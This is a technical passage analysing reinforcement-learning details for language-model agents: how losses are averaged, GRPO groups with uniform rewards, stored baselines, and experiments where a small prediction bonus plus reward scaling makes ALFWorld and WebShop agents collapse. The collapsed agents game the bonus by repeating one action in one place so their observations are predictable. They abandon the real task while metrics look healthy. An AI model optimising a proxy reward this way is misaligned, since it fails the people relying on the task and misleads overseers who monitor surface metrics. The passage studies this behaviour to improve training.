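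Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' explanation accounts only for the denominator. A longer answer has a larger divisor, but it also has more terms in the sum, which is why both failures in the table have a total weight of −0.25 under per-trajectory averaging. But the policy gradient requires equal weights per token, and equal totals make the weights per token unequal when the lengths differ. Fatemi and colleagues rely on this inequality in one of their own theorems, which shows that the shorter of two correct answers generally gets the stronger push on its first token because of the ratio of their lengths.

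Another of their theorems, which doesn't depend on the division, shows that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended the answer. But a negative advantage equally lowers the probability of every earlier token, each of which continued the answer, so the theorem doesn't show that failures get longer overall.

The two papers agree that failed answers tend to get longer and successful ones shorter, and that longer answers needn't mean better reasoning. Their remedies differ. Liu and colleagues change the loss, while Fatemi and colleagues add a second training phase on problems that the model solves at least occasionally. With PPO and only eight such problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens over four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent, but only because of a gain on a science and engineering test,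 as accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on all three mathematics tests.

The choice of problems clearly affects length, but both explanations predict this result, since dividing by length also favours short successes. Training on the same problems while dividing by a constant instead of by length would help distinguish the two explanations.

The sign of the raw reward matters less under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean gives failures negative advantages and successes positive ones, whatever their rewards were. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four olympiad problems it could not solve, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the KL penalty.

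### Long failures in agents

A trajectory's length counts every token the agent writes across its turns, including tool calls, but not the masked tool output. If one failed trajectory contains 20 searches in 5,000 tokens and another contains two in 500, per-trajectory averaging gives each token in the first a tenth of the penalty given to each token in the second. The loss therefore favours taking more turns once an attempt has gone wrong, just as it favours writing more text in mathematics.

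Despite this, some agent developers have chosen per-trajectory averaging. *EviRover* (2026), which trains an agent to find objects in images using web searches, argues that token-level averaging lets a few long trajectories dominate. It measures this by the effective number of trajectories, $(\sum_i L_i)^2/\sum_i L_i^2$, which is only 2.3 for the group of four above. The failures in that group also have more than twice the total weight of the successes. Penalising a likely action spreads its probability over the alternatives, so too many penalties can make the agent's behaviour more random. These are good reasons to worry about noise and stability, but *EviRover* also treats the unequal total weights as an error in themselves, although the policy gradient requires them.

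In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice on agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld or buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ALFWorld, failures often run to the limit of 50 turns. In one pair of attempts at the same task, a success took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, while a failure took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. Token-level averaging gives the failure 79.5 per cent of the pair's token weight.

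Their training code treats each turn as a separate example. If it averages rewards over turns instead of trajectories, the mean for this pair is 14/64, or 0.22, instead of 0.5, and length then changes the advantages as well as their weights. The table shows final success rates in per cent for runs that used the correct mean over trajectories, so the runs differ only in how they average the loss.

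| Benchmark and model size | Token-level averaging | Per-trajectory averaging |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 38.3 | 82.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion parameters | 61.7 | 81.2 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion, mean of two further runs | 66.8 | 86.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 58.6 | 70.3 |

Token-level averaging does much worse than per-trajectory averaging in every ALFWorld run, even though it is closer to the true policy gradient, probably because long failures outweigh the successes. With the wrong mean, token-level averaging reached 73.4 and 74.2 per cent on ALFWorld, better than with the correct one. The wrong mean gives successes larger advantages and failures smaller ones, which roughly offsets the extra weight of long failures. On WebShop, where successes and failures have similar lengths, per-trajectory averaging led to complete successes more often but a slightly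 lower average task score.

ALFWorld's 50-turn limit may also hide the harm of dividing by length, because failures that already reach the limit can't get longer. An agent with a much higher limit can prolong its failures further. Zhang and colleagues describe AsyncWebRL, a June 2026 method for web agents that instead lets a trajectory's weight grow with its number of steps, so that long failures get a stronger penalty and the agent learns to stop sooner.

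Testing whether dividing by length makes an agent's failures longer requires counting the turns and tokens in failed trajectories throughout training, in runs that differ only in how the loss is averaged. Success rates can't show this. Zhang and colleagues found that episode length differed between their methods, but they present the differences as diagnostic, not as evidence of cause. For agents, then, the claim that failures get longer is a prediction from the loss, supported mainly by experiments in mathematics.

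## Groups in which every trajectory gets the same reward

When every trajectory in a group gets the same reward, that reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore gets no learning signal from the rewards, whether eight attempts all succeed with a reward of 1 or all fail with a reward of 0. Dropping the division by the standard deviation or changing how the loss averages over tokens doesn't help, because subtracting the mean already makes every advantage zero.

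### What still acts on the model

When every trajectory in a group gets the same reward, only the parts of the loss outside the advantage still affect the update. The usual one is the KL penalty, which pulls the trained model back towards the reference model, more strongly the further it has moved away. A uniform group can therefore undo a little of what the model learned from other groups. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sets its coefficient to zero but keeps a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so uniform groups in its GRPO runs only pushed the model towards more random choices.

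*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of the KL penalty by running GRPO on 190 problems from the MATH dataset. A small Qwen model had either solved each problem in all 512 attempts or failed it in all 512. On this "Zero-Variance MATH" set, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. This follows from the algebra, so the experiment is mainly a check that real training code behaves the same way. It doesn't rule out that another method could learn from these problems.

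### How often groups are uniform

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ attempts get the same reward is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups are less likely to be uniform, but the likelihood falls slowly when the success rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. At a 5 per cent success rate, doubling the group from 8 to 16 requires twice as many attempts and still leaves 44 per cent of groups uniform. The average success rate over a training set is a poor guide to the share of uniform groups. If the agent solves half the tasks 99 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time, its average is 50 per cent, yet 92 per cent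 of its groups of eight are uniform.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained one Qwen model to call tools in single-turn requests and another to do so in multi-turn conversations. In both cases, only about 20 per cent of prompts produced groups in which rewards differed, even though they had already filtered the single-turn data to remove prompts that were too easy or too hard. They split the conversations into single steps, so each group contained several versions of the next response, not several complete trajectories. An agent that has to get many steps right in a row would probably have more groups in which every attempt fails.

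The share of groups with uniform rewards can also grow during training. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) logged 16,882 steps of ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems, with groups of eight. Rewards were uniform in 58.8 per cent of the steps overall, rising from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late, probably because the model had learned to solve more of the problems on every attempt. The number of prompts with only correct answers also kept rising in *DAPO*.

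### All-failure problems and performance

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether problems with no successful attempt hold training back. They compared a naive and a stronger variant of GRPO at several checkpoints and divided each variant's test score by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. The share of problems with no successful attempt had a correlation of −0.86 with this relative score.

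The correlation doesn't show that all-failure problems cause poor performance. A weaker model fails more training problems and also scores lower on tests, so its weakness could explain both. Successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs. Because the better variant always has a relative score of 1, the correlation also partly measures a difference between two runs, which may have several causes.

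A better test would be to reduce the number of all-failure problems and see whether the score changes. Zhang and colleagues come close to this with their method, AERO, which makes eight attempts at each problem and, if all eight fail, makes two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of all-failure problems fell from 33.6 per cent under GRPO to 26.1 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 34.0 to 34.5 per cent, which is within chance variation. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 24.4 to 17.8 per cent and accuracy rose from 46.9 to 48.0 per cent. AERO also discards many failed attempts and used about half as much computation as GRPO, so these results don't isolate the effect either, but they don't suggest a large one.

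### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The training code discards every uniform group and samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. Each batch has 512 prompts with 16 attempts each. If 20 per cent of prompts gave mixed groups, as in the tool-calling runs, filling the batch would take about 2,560 prompts and 40,960 attempts.

Throwing away zeros makes the average update longer but doesn't change its direction. Let $g$ be a group's update, without a KL penalty. Uniform groups contribute nothing to its average, so

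$$\mathbb{E}[g]=P(\text{mixed})\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}],\qquad \mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{P(\text{mixed})}.$$

Here $P(\text{mixed})$ is the share of mixed groups over all prompts, so every prompt's contribution grows by the same factor. AdamW largely cancels such a factor, as Fontana and colleagues showed. The remaining effect is less noise, because the update averages over 512 informative groups instead of about 100. Keeping the uniform groups and making the batch five times as large would have much the same effect. Dynamic sampling therefore works like increasing the batch size as uniform groups become more common.

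Discarding groups in which every trajectory gets the same reward loses no training signal, because every advantage in them is zero. This weakens the argument in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) that discarding them biases training towards problems of middling difficulty, since hard problems rarely produce a group with mixed rewards. Hard problems do often go unused, however. With groups of eight, a problem with a 1 per cent success rate has about a 45 per cent chance of producing no mixed group in ten passes through the data. *Reinforce-Ada* makes more attempts at hard problems to avoid this.

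*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) makes the other criticism, that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. It argues that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a hard prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule can't do this, because it removes whole groups and keeps any group with at least one success and one failure, so the effect, if real, must have had another cause.

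The evidence that dynamic sampling helps is mixed. Adding it as the last component of DAPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single component. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts in each step. When Zhang and colleagues gave all of DAPO and GRPO the same number of attempts, their average mathematics scores differed by less than one percentage point. On programming problems, DAPO scored 25.2 per cent and GRPO 23.8.

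How much dynamic sampling slows training depends on the task. *DAPO* argues that the longest answers dominate generation time, so extra prompts needn't slow training down. But in tool calling, where outputs are much shorter than in mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling significantly increased training time. They also found that a prompt the model had solved in every attempt during one pass through the data stayed solved in the next pass more than 80 per cent of the time for single-turn requests, and more than 90 per cent for multi-turn conversations. Their code therefore skips recently solved prompts before sampling anything. It also updates on only the most contrasting attempts in each group. With both changes, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast on single-turn requests and 2.6 times as fast on conversations. Skipping prompts is riskier than discarding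 them after sampling, however, because the code can't detect whether the agent has got worse at a prompt it no longer attempts.

Resampling the same prompt until it produces a mixed group changes the objective by weighting each prompt by the inverse of its probability of producing a mixed group. This weight is 3.0 at a 5 per cent success rate and 1.01 at 50 per cent. AERO moves training in this direction by retrying failed problems, but its budget limits the effect.

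### The conditioning bias

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that centred advantages are wrong on average in mixed groups. They compare the advantage $R_i-\mu$ with the value it would have if the baseline were the true success rate, $R_i-p$. Over all groups, $\mu$ averages $p$ and there is no error. Over mixed groups only, it averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

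A mixed group of eight, with both successes and failures, has a mean reward of at least 1/8, however hard the task. At a success rate of 5 per cent, the expected mean of such a group is 0.149, nearly three times the true rate. The advantages are therefore too low on hard tasks and, by the same argument, too high on easy ones. The error is zero at $p=0.5$ and small near it, with an expected mean of 0.406 at a success rate of 40 per cent.

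Yang and colleagues also calculate how often the error occurs, assuming groups of two to eight and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. In mixed groups, the advantage is too low more than 63 per cent of the time when the success rate is below one half, more than 78 per cent when it is below one quarter, and always when it is below one eighth. On easy tasks, the advantage is too high equally often. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error.

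All this is consistent with an unbiased gradient over all groups, as the average advantages for the 5 per cent task show.

| Attempt | True success rate as baseline | Group mean, all groups | Group mean, mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.950 | +0.831 | +0.831 |
| Failure | −0.050 | −0.044 | −0.145 |

A success on such a hard task almost always belongs to a mixed group, so its average advantage is the same in the last two columns. That average is 7/8 of 0.950, and the factor of 7/8 is the same for every task. Failures in mixed groups get more than three times the average penalty for all failures, because about 70 per cent of failures occur in all-failure groups, where the penalty is zero. Leaving out those zeros overstates the average penalty.

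The distorted advantages don't turn the update in a wrong direction either. On average, the direction that makes a successful trajectory more probable is $\nabla p/p$, and the corresponding direction for a failed trajectory is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Putting these into the formula for the centred update of a group with $k$ successes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid k]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

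This points along $\nabla p$ for every $k$, so selecting groups by their number of successes can change only its length. For the 5 per cent task, 33.7 per cent of groups are mixed, and their average update is $2.60\,\nabla p$. The average over all groups is therefore $0.875\,\nabla p$, which is 7/8 of the true gradient, as for any other task.

Yang and colleagues state that their theorems apply only to mixed groups and that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. They still suggest that the bias can make a model learn too little from hard questions. That doesn't follow, because a hard task produces few mixed groups, but their average update is correspondingly large. A filter that also discards some mixed groups, as BlueLM-GUI's can, does remove real updates from hard and easy tasks.

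Their remedy tracks the model's recent success rate and gives extra weight to questions that are hard relative to it. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) similarly amplifies the advantages of rare correct answers found by dynamic sampling. Such methods may work because extra weight on hard tasks is useful, not because they correct a biased gradient. Ge and colleagues' results on dividing by the standard deviation also suggest that this extra weight is useful.

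Amplifying rare successes is risky because a success on a very hard problem may be a fluke. In the difficulty study behind Zero-Variance MATH, training only on problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts produced an average score 5.75 points lower than training on the full dataset. In one extreme test, the model trained on a single geometry problem for which it had earned the reward by stating the right answer without reasoning. Its average response shrank from 511 to 46 tokens, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent.

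### Advantages from token entropy

RL-ZVP, which Le, Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps uniform groups and gives them advantages based on the entropy of each token. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.056 if the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, and 0.693, about twelve times as large, if it gives each a probability of 0.5. RL-ZVP concentrates the update on high-entropy tokens because these are often the points where the model chooses between approaches.

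An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives some support for this. They took 2,460 mathematics problems that a model had solved and randomly replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in each solution. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones.

But entropy measures uncertainty, not whether a choice was right. Because it is never negative, it can't distinguish an all-success group from an all-failure one, so the raw reward has to set the direction of the update. Even then, a failed attempt may contain many good decisions. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check individual steps in failed solutions, it judged 51.5 per cent of the steps correct. Entropy doesn't identify which uncertain choice led to the failure. Yu and colleagues' method has a similar limitation in uniform groups, where it combines the raw reward with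 a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) tests this weakness by training only on uniform groups. Its method, CPO, replaces entropy with a token-level contrast intended to track correctness, and it beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 per cent on average. This suggests that models can learn from uniform groups and that entropy isn't the best signal to use, although the comparison comes from the paper that proposes CPO.

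*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline that also replays earlier prompts. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 29.0 on language tasks after training, up from 25.2 before. Some or all of that gain may come from the rest of the pipeline.

An entropy-based advantage may also favour the wrong tokens in agents that call tools. Liu and colleagues found that entropy stayed much higher in the model's reasoning than in its tool calls, which follow a fixed format. Training would then mostly change how the agent reasons, even if a wrong value in a tool call had caused the failure.

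### Stored baselines

Another remedy is to store the agent's past success rate and use it as the baseline. If the stored rate is 0.3, every attempt in an all-success group gets an advantage of +0.7, and every attempt in an all-failure group gets −0.3. This restores the reward level that subtracting the group mean removes, so eight successes count as better than usual and eight failures as worse.

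If $b$ is the stored rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the vectors $u_i$ in the group, the update splits into two parts:

$$\frac1G\sum_i(R_i-b)\,u_i=\frac1G\sum_i(R_i-\mu)\,u_i+(\mu-b)\,\bar u .$$

The first part is the ordinary centred update, which is zero in a uniform group. The second part pushes the probability of every attempt in the same direction. As long as $b$ does not depend on the current group, the total is an unbiased estimate of the gradient for any value of $b$, by the original argument for baselines.

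Using a stored success rate $b$ as the baseline recovers little gradient from all-failure groups when the agent rarely succeeds. The probability of an all-failure group is $(1-p)^G$, and its gradient is $-G(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$, so these groups contribute $b\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$ to the average update. For a task with a 5 per cent success rate, an accurate stored rate and groups of eight, that is $0.035\,\nabla p$. All-failure groups then make up 66 per cent of all groups but contribute only 3.5 per cent of the expected gradient, because a reward of zero is close to the stored rate.

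A stored baseline also adds noise, because $\bar u$ averages to zero over many groups but not within one. A stale baseline adds more. If the agent's success rate has risen to 0.9 while the stored rate is still 0.3, 43 per cent of groups of eight are all successes, and every attempt in them gets +0.7 when +0.1 would be right. Over all groups, the typical size of $\mu-b$ is 0.61, compared with 0.11 for an up-to-date baseline. The update is still correct on average, but it is much noisier. This is a concern if the code stores a rate for each prompt and each prompt comes up only once per pass through the data.

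BV-Blend avoids the long wait by storing statistics for clusters of similar prompts. A fixed encoder turns each prompt into a vector and assigns it to a cluster, and the training code keeps a moving average of the cluster's mean reward $\mu_c$ and variance $v_c$. It then mixes these with the group's own statistics:

$$b=w\,\mu_c+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad s^2=w\,v_c+(1-w)\,\sigma^2,\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-b}{s}.$$

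The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the cluster's rewards vary little and when they come from many attempts. The table assumes a cluster mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21.

| Method | Advantage in an all-success group | Advantage in an all-failure group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Stored mean, no division | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| BV-Blend, $w=0.5$ | +1.08 | −0.46 |
| BV-Blend, $w=1$ | +1.53 | −0.65 |

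An easy prompt in a hard cluster nearly always gets positive advantages, and a hard prompt in an easy cluster nearly always gets negative ones, regardless of how the agent's attempt compares with its usual performance on that prompt. In the reported settings, each new batch in which a cluster appears accounts for 90 per cent of that cluster's moving average. Because a batch contains only 16 prompts with eight attempts each, the stored mean may come mostly from one or two prompts. Weighting recent batches this heavily makes the baseline less stale but noisier.

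Chang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged six mathematics accuracy scores. The average was 45.5 per cent with GRPO and 51.7 with BV-Blend. With BV-Blend's weight fixed at $w=0.5$, it was 43.7, below GRPO, even though this version also gives uniform groups non-zero advantages. Non-zero advantages alone are therefore not enough to improve training. The full method's gain may come as much from its different divisor, or from how it sets the weight in mixed groups, as from the non-zero advantages in uniform groups. The ablations don't separate these effects.

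AERO has a simpler substitute that needs no history. It estimates the success rate as if it had seen one extra success and one extra failure, which gives 0.1 after eight failures and 0.9 after eight successes. Failures are then slightly below the baseline and successes slightly above it. In a separate test, adding this to GRPO raised accuracy only from 31.8 to 32.2 per cent. It also made the gradients about 1.5 times as large, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

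None of these baselines can show the agent how to solve a task it has never solved. If a cluster's history also contains only failures, BV-Blend's stored mean is 0, so the advantages are zero again. AERO's estimate makes them negative, but that only makes the sampled failures less likely. To learn more from such a group, the agent needs a successful example from elsewhere or a reward that distinguishes between failures.

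## Small bonus rewards in failed groups: the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments

A small bonus for something the agent can do well even when it fails, such as predicting what it will see next, can distinguish between failed attempts. The advantages in an all-failure group are then no longer zero, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes them as large as if the attempts had differed in success.

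Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this with 74 preregistered arms (training runs that each use one combination of settings). The agents are Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. They work in ALFWorld, WebShop and HiddenRule-Gym, a synthetic task with hidden rules for operating devices in several rooms. The title refers to the puzzle of why people don't shut themselves in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, if the brain tries to minimise surprise, as some theories hold. Wang's agents did something similar to shutting themselves in a dark room when the prediction score was part of the reward.

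### The prediction bonus

At every step, the agent predicts a few features of its next observation, including its location and whether it will see any objects. A program checks the prediction and gives it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The bonus is the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, which is normally 0.1. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate scores cancel:

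$$\sum_t \lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})=\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0).$$

The total bonus therefore lies between −0.1 and +0.1, which is small compared with the reward of 10 for success in ALFWorld. It resembles potential-based shaping, a standard way to add intermediate rewards, but lacks that method's guarantee of not changing which behaviour is best. The guarantee requires a score that is independent of the agent's policy, and $\Phi_t$ measures the quality of the agent's own predictions.

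### How the coefficient cancels

Suppose every trajectory in a group fails and gets the same task reward $C$. Let $s_i$ be the total change in trajectory $i$'s prediction score and $p_i$ its total penalty for invalid actions, which cost 0.1 each. The reward is $R_i=C+\lambda s_i-p_i$. Centring removes $C$, and scaling gives

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)-(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma_{\lambda s-p}+\delta},$$

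where $\sigma_{\lambda s-p}$ is the standard deviation of $\lambda s_i-p_i$ and $\delta$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. If the bonus supplies nearly all the spread, the penalty and $\delta$ are negligible and the standard deviation is about $\lambda\sigma_s$. The coefficient then cancels:

$$A_i\approx\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

This requires $\lambda\sigma_s$ to be much larger than both $\delta$ and the standard deviation of the penalties, $\sigma_p$. If the penalties dominate, the advantage is about $-(p_i-\bar p)/\sigma_p$, which doesn't contain $\lambda$ either. So $\lambda$ matters only when $\lambda\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_p$ are of similar size.

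The table shows a group of four failures whose prediction scores change by +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6.

| $\lambda$ | Advantages with no invalid actions | Advantages if the first trajectory makes one invalid action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.27, +0.54, −0.42, −1.39 |
| 0.1 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | −0.51, +1.52, +0.17, −1.18 |
| 0.01 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | −1.73, +0.68, +0.58, +0.48 |

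Without invalid actions, making the bonus a hundred times smaller does not change the advantages in a failed group. The size of a small penalty for tool calls cancels out in the same way. In a group with two successes and two failures, however, the standard deviation is about 5, so a bonus of 0.1 adds only 0.02 to an advantage.

The coefficient would matter again if $\delta$ dominated the denominator. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes this case, but $\delta$ is only one millionth in Wang's code. A $\delta$ of 1 would shrink the bonus-only advantages at $\lambda=0.1$ to about a twentieth of their size, but would shrink the advantages in a group with one success in four only to about four fifths. None of the 74 arms used a $\delta$ that large.

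### Pooling steps instead of trajectories

Wang's code treats every step as a separate training example with its own reward. A group has four trajectories of up to 50 steps each, and the code computes one mean and one standard deviation over all the group's step rewards, up to 200. It then applies each step's advantage to the tokens the agent wrote at that step.

Under this scheme, the limit on the total bonus does not stop normalisation from amplifying small bonuses. Suppose the prediction score in four failed trajectories alternates between 0 and 1, so the bonuses alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 and add up to zero in each trajectory. The four trajectories then have equal rewards, and comparing them as wholes would give each an advantage of zero. Comparing their steps instead gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and advantages that alternate between +1 and −1.

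A larger pool also allows larger advantages. An advantage is largest when one value differs from $n-1$ equal ones. Its size is then $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ if the standard deviation divides by $n-1$, which is 1.5 for a pool of four and about 14 for a pool of 200. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured positive and negative advantages of magnitude 5 to 9, which a pool of four trajectories can't produce.

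Other training code forms the pool differently. *RL Algorithms for Agents*, the documentation for the rLLM training library, describes two options for agents that take many steps. One computes an advantage from each trajectory's final reward and copies it to all the earlier steps. The other compares only steps at the same position, such as all the first steps. With four trajectories, either pool has at most four values, which limits advantages to 1.5. The coefficient would still cancel if the pooled rewards included the bonus. Wang's GRPO runs all use step-level pooling, so they don't show whether an agent would also collapse under trajectory-level pooling.

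### The collapse on ALFWorld

Wang compared each agent with one trained by GRPO without the bonus. The success rates below are percentages over 140 test games.

| Model | No bonus | Bonus and scaling | First training evaluation with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 17.9 | 0.0 | Step 30 |
| 4 billion parameters | 42.9 | 0.7 | Step 85 |
| 8 billion parameters | 45.0 | 0.0 | Step 65 |

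The two larger agents improved at first, reaching 34 and 41 per cent by about step 25, and then declined. By the end, all three agents predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and solved almost no tasks.

A replay of twelve episodes with the smallest agent shows how it did this. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent. Repeating one action in one place makes the next observation easy to predict. The smallest agent also took invalid actions in 0.5 per cent of steps, compared with 17.3 per cent for the healthy agent, so a developer who monitored only valid actions and prediction accuracy would have thought that training was going well.

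The decline reinforces itself because, as the agent succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures and the bonus controls more of the update. In the two runs where Wang logged the share of all-failure groups, it rose to 100 per cent. Once every prediction is correct, the score stops changing and the bonus also falls to zero, so the agent has no reward signal from which to learn to recover. It didn't recover after another 120 steps of training, or when Wang switched off the scaling 70 steps after the first evaluation with no successes. Gradually reducing $\lambda$ to zero worked only when the reduction finished during the early improvement. That run ended at 40.1 per cent, while a run with a slower reduction ended at zero.

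To test the cancellation, Wang trained the four-billion-parameter agent with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Success rates averaged 1.0, 0.0 and 1.0 per cent over the last six evaluations in training. The largest advantages in all-failure groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend over the tenfold range of $\lambda$, as Wang had predicted before the runs finished.

The sweep shows that a smaller coefficient doesn't help, but it doesn't prove that the bonus supplied most of the spread throughout training. At $\lambda=0.01$, the standard deviation of the step bonuses can't exceed 0.01, because the prediction score changes by at most 1. The standard deviation of the penalties exceeds that whenever more than about 1 per cent of steps are invalid. The penalties therefore probably contributed more of the spread than the bonus until the agent had almost stopped taking invalid actions.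 Large advantages don't prove that the bonus mattered more either, since if one step in fifty were invalid, that step would get an advantage of −7 with no bonus.

Wang acknowledges this problem and relies instead on a comparison with the runs without a bonus, which had the same penalty and scaling but didn't collapse. This is convincing evidence that the bonus is necessary for the collapse, but it doesn't show how much of the spread the bonus supplied at each stage.

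All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the scaling on ALFWorld or WebShop, with no other countermeasure, collapsed. Chance can't explain so many falls to near zero. However, all the results come from one independent researcher, one code base, one family of models and mostly one kind of bonus, with a training budget a quarter of the usual size. Most of the arms that test the mechanism also used a single random seed. Preregistration makes it harder to change a prediction afterwards, but it doesn't detect an error in shared code. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) is also a preprint that has changed since July. Its title originally ended in "and What Actually Works", which Wang later replaced with the claim that the channel, not the content, decides what works.

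### Removing the division

The most informative experiment changes only one setting, a flag that turns off division by the group's standard deviation but keeps the centring. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, in the documentation for the widely used training library verl, describes this flag. Wang's code is based on verl and has the same flag. The table shows the four-billion-parameter agent's success rate (%) over 140 games for runs with the same random seed.

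| | With scaling | Centring only |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 42.9 | 57.9 |
| Prediction bonus | 0.7 | 52.9 |

The agent collapses only when the bonus and the scaling are both present. Without scaling, the bonus keeps its intended size of about 0.1, compared with 10 for a success. The bonus also brings no clear benefit, since the agent did slightly better without it.

Centring alone also beat ordinary GRPO by 15 points when there was no bonus. This contrasts with Ge and colleagues' finding that scaling can help on mathematics questions, but the 15-point gap comes from a single pair of runs whose confidence intervals overlap slightly. Removing the scaling can also fail with some combinations of rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports that, in a tool-calling experiment, a small model trained without scaling never learned the required output format.

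Wang also tried keeping the scaling and skipping every group in which all the attempts failed. This prevented the collapse but discarded between 23 and 77 per cent of the samples at each step. Wang calls it a partial rescue because success during training was 39.6 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent without a bonus. In the 140-game test, however, the success rates were 40.7 and 42.9 per cent, a difference well within chance variation. The filter has to check whether the task succeeded rather than look for equal rewards, because the bonus makes total rewards differ even within failed groups.

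Scaling the bonus separately and limiting its contribution to 0.1 worked less well. Two runs scored 27.9 and 32.1 per cent, below their respective baselines of 42.9 and 40.7. When the bonuses in a group are almost equal, separate scaling still enlarges the small differences between them, up to the limit.

Runs with other algorithms suggest the same cause. With the same bonus, PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by the group's standard deviation, ended at 37.5 and 40.6 per cent. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, ended at 48.4 per cent. Group-in-group policy optimisation, which adds comparisons between individual steps but still divides by the group's standard deviation, collapsed to zero. These are single runs with small evaluations, so they show which methods collapse but not which of the others is best.

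Putting the prediction task in a separate loss also avoids the scaling. Wang trained the agent to write the correct description of its next observation and left the reward unchanged. Three runs of the four-billion-parameter agent scored 68.6, 57.9 and 52.1 per cent, all above their baselines. But two runs trained on shuffled descriptions scored 81.4 and 67.9 per cent, and one trained on random words scored 87.1, so the gain doesn't seem to come from learning how the environment works. With eight billion parameters, two of the three runs with correct descriptions collapsed to zero. Reward scaling can't explain those failures, because the separate loss doesn't use advantages.

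### WebShop and the synthetic task

WebShop gives partial credit, scoring each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request. Wang used a small shop with 1,000 products and a full one with 1.18 million. Without the bonus, the four-billion-parameter agent bought exactly the right product for 60.0 per cent of 200 requests in the small shop and 28.5 per cent in the full one. With the bonus and the scaling, it did so for 0.5 per cent in both.

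In the small shop, the agent's success rate never rose above 9.4 per cent during training. In the full shop, it kept up with the baseline for about 60 steps, then fell, and was zero from about step 105. Removing the scaling brought the success rate in the small shop back to 57.5 per cent.

The scaling is therefore harmful on WebShop too, but groups of identical failures can't be the cause, because partial credit prevents them from forming. Wang suggests that task scores within a group sometimes differ so little that the bonus still dominates. This is plausible, since a bonus of up to 0.1 can reach a tenth of the maximum task score in WebShop but only a hundredth in ALFWorld. But the share of the spread in rewards that came from the bonus wasn't recorded, so the explanation is untested.

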